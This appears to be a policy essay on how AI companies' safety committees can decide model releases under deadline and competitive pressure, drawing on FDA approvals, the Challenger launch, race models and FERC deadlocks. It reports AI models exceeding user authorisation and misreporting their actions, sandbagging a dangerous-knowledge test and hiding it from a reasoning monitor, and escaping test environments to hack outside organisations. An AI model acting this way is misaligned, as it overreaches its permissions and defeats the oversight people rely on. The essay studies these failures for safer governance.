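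*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

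FDA officials soon challenged the result, and the argument continued over a 2012 follow-up study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the follow-up contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. In their corrected data, the link between time pressure and safety was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

Two studies from 2017 also disagree. In one, FDA officials examined more than 200 drugs and found that approval close to the agency's deadline didn't predict safety problems, as Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Officials*. But only 11 of those drugs left the market and 30 received new warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The other, by Downing and colleagues, also counted milder safety notices, for a total of 123 events. It found 1.9 times as many safety events among near-deadline approvals, according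 to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*.

Even a reliable link between approval near the deadline and later harm wouldn't prove that rushed reviews caused the harm. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often, and they may also be more dangerous.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) partly avoids this problem by studying dates that no law imposes. If regulators spread their approvals evenly, about 8% would fall in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% across the other countries in the study. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones before Lunar New Year.

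Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, although the American estimate was only borderline significant. They were no more novel than other drugs. Drugs whose application dates implied a December decision were no more harmful either, so companies don't seem to have timed their applications to have their most harmful drugs reviewed then. More likely, regulators wanted to finish pending work before the holidays.

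Regulators could also finish pending work by rejecting drugs. Cohen and colleagues think they approve drugs instead because people count approvals, while nobody sees the patients whom a rejection protected. Similarly, people can see an AI company's launches but not the disasters it avoided.

The study suggests a "holding tank", in which drugs that regulators approve at a busy time get one more review afterwards. An AI company could do the same with any deployment its committee approves in the last two days before a planned launch. The committee would review the decision again after a weekend, before anyone outside the company had access. This would cause little disruption if the company announced launch dates only after the second review.

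### The FDA's one-month reviews

In June 2025, the FDA announced much tighter deadlines for companies with a "national priority voucher", which could expect a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. To qualify, a drug had to serve one of five national priorities, such as meeting a large medical need or being affordable.

Some of the extra speed came from starting earlier. Reviewers read parts of an application as they arrived and had more contact with the company, then sent their recommendations to a council of senior officials. By November 2026, the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

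Accounts differ on how much power the council had. People familiar with the programme told the Associated Press that senior officials voted to approve drugs without staff reviewers taking part, and some reviewers reported pressure to skip steps, according to Star Tribune's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*. The FDA says the council only makes recommendations and the director of the drug centre decides (Rep. Auchincloss's office, 2026). The commissioner chaired the council and did not vote on approvals, but many of its members reported directly to him, as the consumer group CSPI (2026) points out, so he could still influence them.

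Aaron Kesselheim, who had resigned from the FDA's committee over aducanumab, told the AP that a review in one to two months "just does not have scientific precedent" (via Newsday). Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

Reviewers could still delay a drug. Reuters reported in January 2026 that they had delayed one by two weeks over its trial data and risk of abuse, and another by more than a month after reports of side effects that included a death. A target is much safer if reviewers can miss it when they see a warning sign.

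The programme may already be over. The commissioner who started it, Marty Makary, left in May, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved it, though the health department denies this. It is too early to know whether the fast approvals were safe, since the median time from approval to a first safety problem in Downing's study was 4.2 years.

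### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the joints between rocket sections. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, but the forecast was far below that.

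NASA managers attacked the evidence. One asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, but the engineers who had objected had no vote. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

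That night, NASA's rules still required the contractor to show that its rocket was ready, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, because the rocket had never flown in such cold.

The same shift can happen in a deployment meeting. Suppose a company requires odds of at least 100 to one that a model is safe, and its tests leave them at 20 to one. The committee should hold the model back. If the chair instead asks the doubters to show that the model is probably unsafe, they have to bring the odds down to even. If each test is right 70% of the time, that would take four more failed tests in a row. The committee would now approve every model with odds between even and 100 to one, although nobody had lowered the official standard.

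Pressure may only partly explain the *Challenger* disaster. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but had gradually come to regard damaged seals as normal because earlier shuttles had returned safely with them. The engineers also presented their case badly, because they didn't compare the damage on cold and warm launches. All four launches below 65°F had damaged the seals, but only three of about twenty warmer ones had.

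Before the results arrive, a safety committee could write its question as "Has the company shown that the safeguards are good enough?" A member who is unsure can honestly answer no. If the chair instead asks, "Does anyone have evidence that we should stop?", the same member will probably stay silent.

### A model of the race

NASA was under pressure to meet its own schedule. An AI company also has to consider what a competitor will do, a problem Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

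*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model in which each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety means slower progress, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

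In the model, how far teams cut corners depends on how much they mind losing, which is called enmity. A team values its own safe win at 1. It values a rival's safe win at 0.5 if enmity is 0.5, and at 0 if enmity is 1.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 0.5, and the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the rival 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is zero. The rival can then win by choosing a safety level just below 0.6, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.6. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.4 (half of 0.8), so the rival chooses the lower safety level and wins.

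The leader can prevent this by cutting its own safety to 0.4. The rival would then have to cut its safety below 0.2 to win, and it has nothing to gain by doing so because letting the leader win is already worth 0.2 to it. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 1, the same lead would give a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

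The table shows the average chance of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more information about rivals' progress, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut corners.

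That result depends on the teams choosing only once, but developers release models every few months and can respond to one another. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats the race as a series of steps, in which a careless developer moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. This is the opposite of the earlier result, but both can hold, because learning that a rival is close can start a race even if being able to check on that rival helps both sides stop one.

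Theorists also disagree about whether greater danger would slow firms down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a high risk rules out perpetual racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms race however large the catastrophe would be. Each firm suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect whether a firm prefers to go first or second. This reasoning is weaker if a firm's own restraint makes a disaster less likely, which it usually would.

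People also seem to race for less calculated reasons. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on their attitude to risk, but also on their opponent's behaviour, their own early choices and a fear of falling behind. In the experiment, the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt people who had been careful.

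The race model probably exaggerates the pressure behind an ordinary launch. In that model, the winner takes everything, but a company that releases a chatbot a month after its competitor usually loses only some of its customers. Before the vote, the committee should ask the executive who wants to launch to estimate that loss in dollars. Members will then know how much a delay would cost, but they will still need other evidence to judge whether the model is safe.

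### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some companies have written the race into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
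- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The best argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, refusing the same requests may lose OpenAI customers and prevent few attacks.

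But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to its least careful competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases a similar model that stops 50%, OpenAI could drop to 55% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but that risk is hard to measure, and several small increases can add up to a large one. A second dangerous model also adds harm of its own, because if authorities persuade one company to withdraw its model, attackers can keep using the other.

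The requirement to confirm what the rival has done could be the most useful part under time pressure. OpenAI would have to test the rival's model properly, which is hard in the 48 hours after its launch. The testers should not belong to the team that wants the exception.

Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar exception in a footnote, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Previous versions also committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made a broader change by separating what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the strongest protections now appear only in the industry recommendations.

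Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that he didn't think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. The new policy is also more honest in one respect, because a company gains little from a promise it expects to break.

But a promise that depends on what rivals do is weakest in a close race, when it is most needed. Chris Painter of METR warned in the same article that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Committee members also lose the argument "our policy requires us to stop", which is easier to defend in a tense meeting than "I think the risk is too high".

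Whether staying in the race makes the world safer depends on how rivals react. Suppose a careful company would cause a disaster 20% of the time if it won, and a careless one 30% of the time if it had no competition. If the careful company competes and wins half the time, the overall risk falls from 30% to 25%. But if competition makes the careless company rush, raising its own risk to 50%, the overall risk becomes 35%, which is worse than if the careful company had stayed out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build human-level AI makes opponents more likely to race too.

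### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months before Anthropic paused its general releases, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 it had released GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions, and then two smaller models, a pace that Gangwar (2026) called "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model, in October.

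On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One test measured whether the model kept to what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Doing worse on both tests is more serious than doing worse on one, because a model that exceeds its instructions and then hides it is hard to correct.

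OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps two to six weeks longer for a new flagship than under the original plan. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the new model second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI therefore remained competitive after holding back GPT-6.1, contrary to what a winner-takes-all theory of competition would predict.

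The decision was easier than some that a committee will face. OpenAI was already selling a model that was only a few weeks old, and the new one did worse on two tests. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious, because another incident after the Hugging Face break-in and the August pause in training would have been embarrassing and perhaps legally expensive. A committee would find it harder to hold back a model that passed most of its tests if the company had no recent predecessor to sell in the meantime and a competitor's launch was in the news.

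Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a good way to detect regressions but a poor standard for approval. A company that approves any model no worse than the last one will keep accepting the same flaws, much as NASA came to accept damaged seals. OpenAI could guard against this by publishing both models' scores on the two tests, along with the fixed level required on each test.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be making such decisions. The objection is fair, since the company could decide differently a few months later. Until a government takes over these decisions, though, the company still needs a good way to make them.

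### What employees think

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

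OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. It announced its pause six days later.

An Axios report that "many employees" are worried about a model doesn't show how many, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. A safety committee could get better evidence, and get it sooner, by polling the staff who have tested or used the model. Each person could anonymously estimate the chance of a serious failure and name its most likely cause. The committee might learn, for example, that 30 of 40 testers put the chance above 5%, which is more precise than a rumour.

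Staff at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would relieve some of the pressure to release a model early, but a competitor's progress would still be a reason to use it in the company's own research. A committee that votes only on public releases would then have no say over the company's most powerful models.

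## Emergency authorization and release in stages

If a committee doesn't have enough evidence to approve a full release by a deadline, it can still approve a smaller one. For example, it might let 50 security firms use the model for a month with its most dangerous functions disabled. This is a provisional approval, meaning permission that is limited in scope or time and that the committee can withdraw.

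Making a release smaller doesn't help by itself. Suppose again that a false approval would cost $1 billion and a false rejection $10 million, a cost ratio of 100. If the odds that the model is safe are only 20 to one, the committee should hold it back. Releasing it to a random 1% of customers would reduce the possible harm to $10 million, but it would also reduce the benefit to $100,000, so the ratio would still be 100.

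A limited release has to cut the harm by more than it cuts the benefit. If the company accepts only vetted users and blocks the model from writing attacks, it might keep half of the benefit and only a twentieth of the harm. The ratio of harm to benefit is then ten, so odds of 20 to one that the model is safe are good enough. The committee could approve this release on the evidence it already has.

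### Two legal tests

The FDA's emergency authorizations use the same idea. The table compares the test for emergency authorization, from the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, with the test for ordinary drug approval. The last column's wording on effectiveness and safety follows the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

| | Emergency authorization | Full approval |
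|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The health secretary must declare that one justifies authorizations | Not needed |
| Effectiveness | It is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective" | Substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies |
| Safety | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | Tests show that the drug is safe for its labelled use |
| Alternatives | No adequate, approved and available alternative | Not part of the test |
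| Conditions | The maker keeps records, someone monitors side effects, and patients learn what is unknown and that they may refuse | The approved label; the FDA can also require further studies |
| End | The declaration ends or the FDA revokes the authorization | No fixed end; the FDA must normally offer the maker a hearing before withdrawing approval |

The FDA can add conditions to an emergency authorization, such as limits on who may give the product and to whom. It must publish its reasons for issuing or revoking an authorization.

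The lower standard of evidence and advance preparation both save time. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) states that the agency can act "within hours or days" if it has already reviewed the data. From February 2020 to March 2021, the FDA issued more than 400 authorizations for Covid-19 products, including ventilators and vaccines. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) describe the kinds of evidence behind them as varied.

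The law is weaker on ending emergency authorizations, because it sets no expiry date for them. The FDA must review each one periodically, and after a year it must tell the maker in writing what obstacles remain to full approval. The Covid-19 public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the separate declaration behind the authorizations stayed in force. An AI company could keep provisional approvals from continuing indefinitely by giving each one an end date.

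### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 19, 2020, President Trump promoted two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, as possible treatments for Covid-19. Nine days later the FDA authorized their use from the national stockpile. The authorization covered hospitalized patients who couldn't take part in a clinical trial, according to Science News' *The FDA has canceled emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19*.

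The request came from BARDA, the federal agency that develops medicines for emergencies. Its director at the time, Rick Bright, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pushed for much wider access and that he had accepted the authorization as a compromise. According to NPR (2020), the early evidence in patients came from small studies that "did not stand up well to scientific scrutiny".

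The FDA took more than six weeks to revoke the authorization after first raising safety concerns, according to BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations*. The decisive evidence came in early June from RECOVERY, a large British trial. Within 28 days, 25.7% of patients on hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 23.5% of those receiving usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result made a benefit unlikely.

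On June 15, BARDA asked the FDA to revoke the authorization. The FDA did so the same day, 79 days after granting it, in a letter to BARDA's acting head (FDA, 2020). It did not need to hold a hearing. The main advantage of provisional approval is that it can be revoked this quickly, although the FDA needed a good trial before it acted.

The FDA may have been able to avoid some of the mistake in March. Its reasons for revoking the authorization included a new analysis of the data it had originally relied on, according to Citeline's *Hydroxychloroquine EUA Is First Rx Victim Of Hahn’s ‘Move Fast, Course Correct’*. The revocation had a limited effect, because both drugs kept their ordinary approvals and doctors could still prescribe them.

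The authorization did little to settle whether the drugs worked. Doctors could report side effects, but without a comparison group they couldn't tell whether a patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug. The FDA's 2017 guidance encourages companies to run controlled trials alongside an emergency authorization, or instead of one. An AI committee should similarly ask which test will answer its open question before the provisional approval expires. If the company hasn't planned one, the committee will know little more by then.

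### The first Covid-19 vaccine

The FDA set its standard for COVID-19 vaccines before it had trial results. In June 2020 it said that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases in a placebo-controlled trial. On October 6 it added that researchers should follow at least half of the volunteers for two months after their final dose before an emergency authorization. Most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks.

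Pfizer had hoped for results in October, but the follow-up rule meant it couldn't apply until after the presidential election on November 3. The White House had held up the guidance for about two weeks, until the FDA published the same criteria in papers for a meeting of its vaccine advisers. Trump called the rules "just another political hit job".

Pfizer and BioNTech applied on November 20. Their trial had about 44,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. Of the 170 volunteers who caught Covid-19 at least a week after their second dose, 162 had received the placebo and eight had received the vaccine, which corresponds to an efficacy of 95%.

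On December 10, the advisers discussed the data in a meeting that anyone could watch online. They voted 17 to four, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. Some of those who voted no wanted more data on 16- and 17-year-olds. The FDA authorized the vaccine the next day, 21 days after the application.

*The Washington Post* reported that the White House chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner to authorize the vaccine that day or resign. The commissioner said this account of their conversation was untrue. The results and the vote were already public by then, so pressure could have changed the timing by only a few hours.

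Later monitoring found a rare risk of heart inflammation, mostly in young men, that the trial had been too small to reveal. A side effect that affects one person in 50,000 will probably not appear among 22,000 vaccinated volunteers. The FDA added a warning in June 2021 and fully approved the vaccine that August.

### Why the two cases ended differently

The White House wanted quick approval in both cases, so political pressure can't explain the difference. For the vaccine, the FDA could point to a numerical requirement it had published before anyone knew which company the requirement would delay, while for hydroxychloroquine it had only the phrase "may be effective", which good results in a few patients can seem to satisfy.

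The open panel also made the evidence harder to misrepresent. No panel considered hydroxychloroquine before its authorization. A public meeting in March would probably have drawn attention to how small the studies were, though it might not have changed the decision.

Procedure doesn't deserve all the credit. The vaccine worked very well and hydroxychloroquine didn't work, so even a careless agency might have got the vaccine right. Also, no large trial was close to finishing in March 2020. If hydroxychloroquine had been effective, waiting until June would have led to more deaths.

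Even the vaccine's 21-day wait for authorization did some harm. Britain authorized the same vaccine on December 2, nine days before the United States, when more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19. The delay did less harm than it might have because doses were scarce at first. An AI company could avoid some of this delay by giving its advisers the data as it arrives and scheduling their meeting before the application is complete.

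### How OpenAI released Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It released the model with several kinds of limits on September 3, 27 days after the announcement.

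OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, describes how the company introduced the model internally. Astra first had to pass alignment tests that could block its internal use. OpenAI then restricted its deployment for a period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent. The company based its monitoring of outside customers on the system it had used internally, so the internal stage helped it prepare for the external release.

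The public release was broad but excluded the strongest cyber functions. A small group of testers received those first, and vetted defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working attack that demonstrates a flaw), compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

The restriction also took such exploits away from defenders, who use them to decide which flaws to fix first. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate security work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). One security executive objected that the limits would mainly hurt honest customers, since freely available models could already do similar things (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). His objection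 would be strong if those models matched Astra, but he gave no test results to show that they did.

For ordinary users, a monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task that looks unauthorized. The monitor runs while the model works and doesn't approve each step in advance, so harm can happen before it reacts. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces doesn't have this monitoring. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the task.

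A more worrying weakness is that the monitor can miss deliberate sabotage. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, though it caught nearly all of them when the model was Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that also saw the model's actions did better in some other experiments but still missed some sabotage.

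OpenAI instructed the model to deceive in these tests. Without such instructions, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. But a staged release depends on noticing trouble in the early stages, and Astra was more capable than its predecessor while its written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour. A committee in that position should require evidence from actions and system logs, which are harder for a model to control than its written reasoning.

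### What the committees did

According to OpenAI, an internal safeguards report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the group's vote, any dissent, or what part the board's Safety and Security Committee played.

OpenAI's decision shared one advantage with the vaccine decision. The company had defined the Critical level before Astra existed, although it was still rewriting its rules for safeguards at that level. But it had no public panel, and outsiders received the full system card only on launch day.

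OpenAI later made several corrections to the card. Six days after the launch, it added more about the limits of its alignment tests, and on September 22 it corrected some health scores because it had set up a test incorrectly. Neither change suggests that the launch was a mistake, but a few outside experts might have asked for both before the decision if they had been given the draft card and a confidential meeting a week earlier.

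### How fast to widen access

A quiet first stage is useful evidence, and a committee can calculate roughly how useful. Suppose 300 testers each run 100 tasks and nothing goes wrong. With 30,000 clean tasks, the committee can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 10,000. (The shortcut is to divide three by the number of tasks.)

Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 failures a week if ten million people each ran ten tasks a week. If the company instead widens access tenfold, to 300,000 tasks, it should expect at most about 30 failures, and it will learn much more about the true rate before widening access again.

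The calculation works only if somebody notices the failures and the first users resemble later ones. Both conditions may roughly hold for accidents, but the second is clearly false for deliberate misuse, because a company that vets its testers has tried to exclude the attackers. A month without misuse among 50 trusted security firms is almost no evidence about what criminals will do. The company has to pay people to attack the model, as OpenAI did with four outside firms before releasing Astra.

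### Triggers for withdrawal

In April 2021, American health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of a clotting disorder among more than 6.8 million doses. They ended the pause ten days later and added a warning. Six cases were enough to justify a pause because the disorder was severe and unusual, and officials were watching for such signals.

An AI company can write its own triggers before a launch, when nobody yet has an interest in explaining a particular event away. For a model like Astra, it might suspend the advanced functions in any of these cases:

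- The model gains access to an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage.
- Someone finds a way to restore the blocked functions, and the company can't fix it within 24 hours.
- The monitoring system fails for more than an hour.
- A vetted customer loses control of an account that has advanced access.

OpenAI has described in detail when it will stop a task or restrict an account. Its framework also allows it to reopen a safety assessment when new data appears, The Decoder reports. But it doesn't seem to have published which events would make it withdraw Astra entirely. The numbers in the list above are only guesses, and a company would need to adjust them after false alarms. Still, a rough trigger that staff understand is better than debating during an incident whether it is serious.

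Whoever is on duty should be able to suspend the release, while only the committee should be able to restore it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A company cannot take back model weights once it has published them, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The company could first run the model on its own servers for several months, but that would only show how the model behaves with its safeguards on. Before publishing, it would also need to test the model with its safeguards removed, as attackers will be able to use it.

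A model can also do harm before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model involved, according to Fortune (2026). Muncaster reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models also reached the internet from a test environment and hacked outside organizations.

Staged drug trials are a better model for this problem than emergency authorization. Before a company first gives an experimental drug to people, it must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The first trial usually involves a few dozen people, and later ones involve hundreds and then thousands. An AI company's safety committee could similarly approve a model's first internal run, limited to a few tasks without internet access, instead of joining the process when the company is nearly ready to launch.

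The third difficulty is that people come to depend on things that were meant to be provisional. The emergency law allows for this by letting patients continue a treatment after its authorization is revoked if their doctor thinks it necessary. AI customers also form habits quickly. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, customers complained, and the company restored it for paying users within days. By September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI had built "dots", a set of always-on agents, on Astra. Withdrawing the model would then have meant withdrawing those agents too, or moving them to another model.

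The FDA has struggled to withdraw drugs even when the evidence was clear. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the maker resisted withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. An AI company can make withdrawal easier by keeping the previous model available, so that customers can switch back the same day.

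### Which decisions suit provisional approval

The table applies these points to six common decisions. It assumes that the committee doesn't yet have enough evidence for full approval.

| Decision | Suitable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give vetted defenders a model that runs on the company's servers | Yes | The company can watch its use and switch it off |
| Update a chatbot for a small share of users | Yes | Most failures are minor and show up quickly |
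| Run a new model internally in an isolated environment | Yes, if the committee approves before the first run | The company can contain and study early failures |
| Let a model change the code that trains or monitors other models | No | It could damage the controls meant to reveal a problem |
| Release a model that may help people make biological weapons, without strong safeguards | No | One success could kill many people before anyone noticed |
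| Publish a model's weights | No | The company can't take them back |

For the last three, a tight deadline does not justify accepting less evidence, because the company may never get a chance to correct a mistake.

Even a suitable temporary approval can gradually become a full one. A company might get permission for a month, then keep extending it and adding customers without ever running the test meant to answer the original question. The committee can prevent this by recording that question with the first approval. If the company asks for a second extension and still has no answer, members should apply the standard for a full release.

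## Deadlock, default outcomes and overrides

The default outcome is what happens under the company's rules when the committee can't reach a decision. Suppose a provisional approval runs out on Friday and the committee can't agree on whether to extend it. If the approval lapses by default, customers lose the model on Saturday. If it continues by default until someone votes to end it, they keep the model.

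The default outcome in a deadlock can matter more than the voting rule. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the model stays unreleased when they disagree, the officer has a veto, but if the chief executive's view prevails, the officer is only an adviser. Such disagreements could be common, since two people who are each right 70% of the time, independently, will disagree 42% of the time.

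### How a tied vote changed an electricity market

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity prices in the United States. It has five seats, needs three members for a quorum and acts by a majority of those present. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824d*, a company must file any change to its prices or market rules with FERC, and the change takes effect after 60 days unless FERC orders otherwise. FERC can suspend a change for up to five months while it investigates, but a suspension also needs a majority.

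In 2014, New England's grid operator held an auction to make sure the region would have enough power plants. There was too little competition, and the annual cost rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. The consumer group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut objected. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had four members at the time, asked the operator for more data but deadlocked on the prices. Two members wanted to examine them and two would have approved them, so the prices took effect by default 60 days after the operator replied.

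The objectors lost in court. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit held that the deadlocked commission had taken no action for the court to review. The objectors could still file a new complaint, but they would have to show that the new price was unreasonable, whereas in a FERC hearing on a proposed increase, the company has to show that the price is reasonable. The tie therefore shifted the burden of proof, much as NASA's managers did on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

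Congress changed the law in 2018. If FERC lacks a quorum, or splits two to two because of a vacancy, incapacity or recusal (a member stepping aside over a conflict of interest), a proposed rate change still takes effect. But the law now treats that outcome as an order, which people can challenge in court, and requires every commissioner to publish a written explanation of their view.

The new provision mattered in a 2021 dispute over PJM, which runs the largest American electricity market. In December 2019, FERC had voted two to one to make PJM apply a minimum price to bids from power plants that received state subsidies. PJM came to think this made some customers pay twice, once for the subsidised plant and again for the plant that won the auction in its place. On July 30, 2021, it filed a much narrower rule. FERC's four members at the time were "divided two against two", according to its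 *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021), so the narrower rule took effect on September 29.

Two votes on a five-seat commission were enough to impose the old rule or to get rid of it. Opponents of the new rule would have needed three.

Some power companies sued, arguing that a divided commission has no reasons of its own, so a court would always have to find the result arbitrary. The Third Circuit rejected this argument because it would let anyone who disliked a change cancel it just by asking for a review. The court considered the commissioners' written statements and upheld the new rule, an approach that Legal Planet's *Reviewing Agency Indecision* (2023) calls "very reasonable". The statements didn't change the outcome in September 2021, but they gave the court some reasoning to check, which the objectors in New England never got.

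Other agencies have the opposite default. The Federal Election Commission has six members, with no more than three from any one party. It needs a majority to investigate a complaint, so a tie ends the complaint.

FERC's default is easier to accept because, if FERC suspends a price increase and later finds the increase unjustified, it can order refunds with interest. An AI company has no comparable way to reverse the harm from a cyberattack.

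### What a tie is worth as evidence

Suppose a committee of four needs a majority to decide, and each member correctly identifies 70% of unsafe models and 70% of safe ones. The committee will split two to two on 26% of models. The table shows how much the results depend on how those ties are resolved.

| After a two-to-two tie | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays unreleased | 8.4% | 65% |
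| The chair has a casting vote | 21.6% | 78% |
| The company releases the model | 34.8% | 92% |

The same four people, with the same evidence, release about four times as many unsafe models under the last rule as under the first. With a casting vote, the committee of four has exactly the same error rates as a committee of three, so the fourth member does not make its decisions more accurate.

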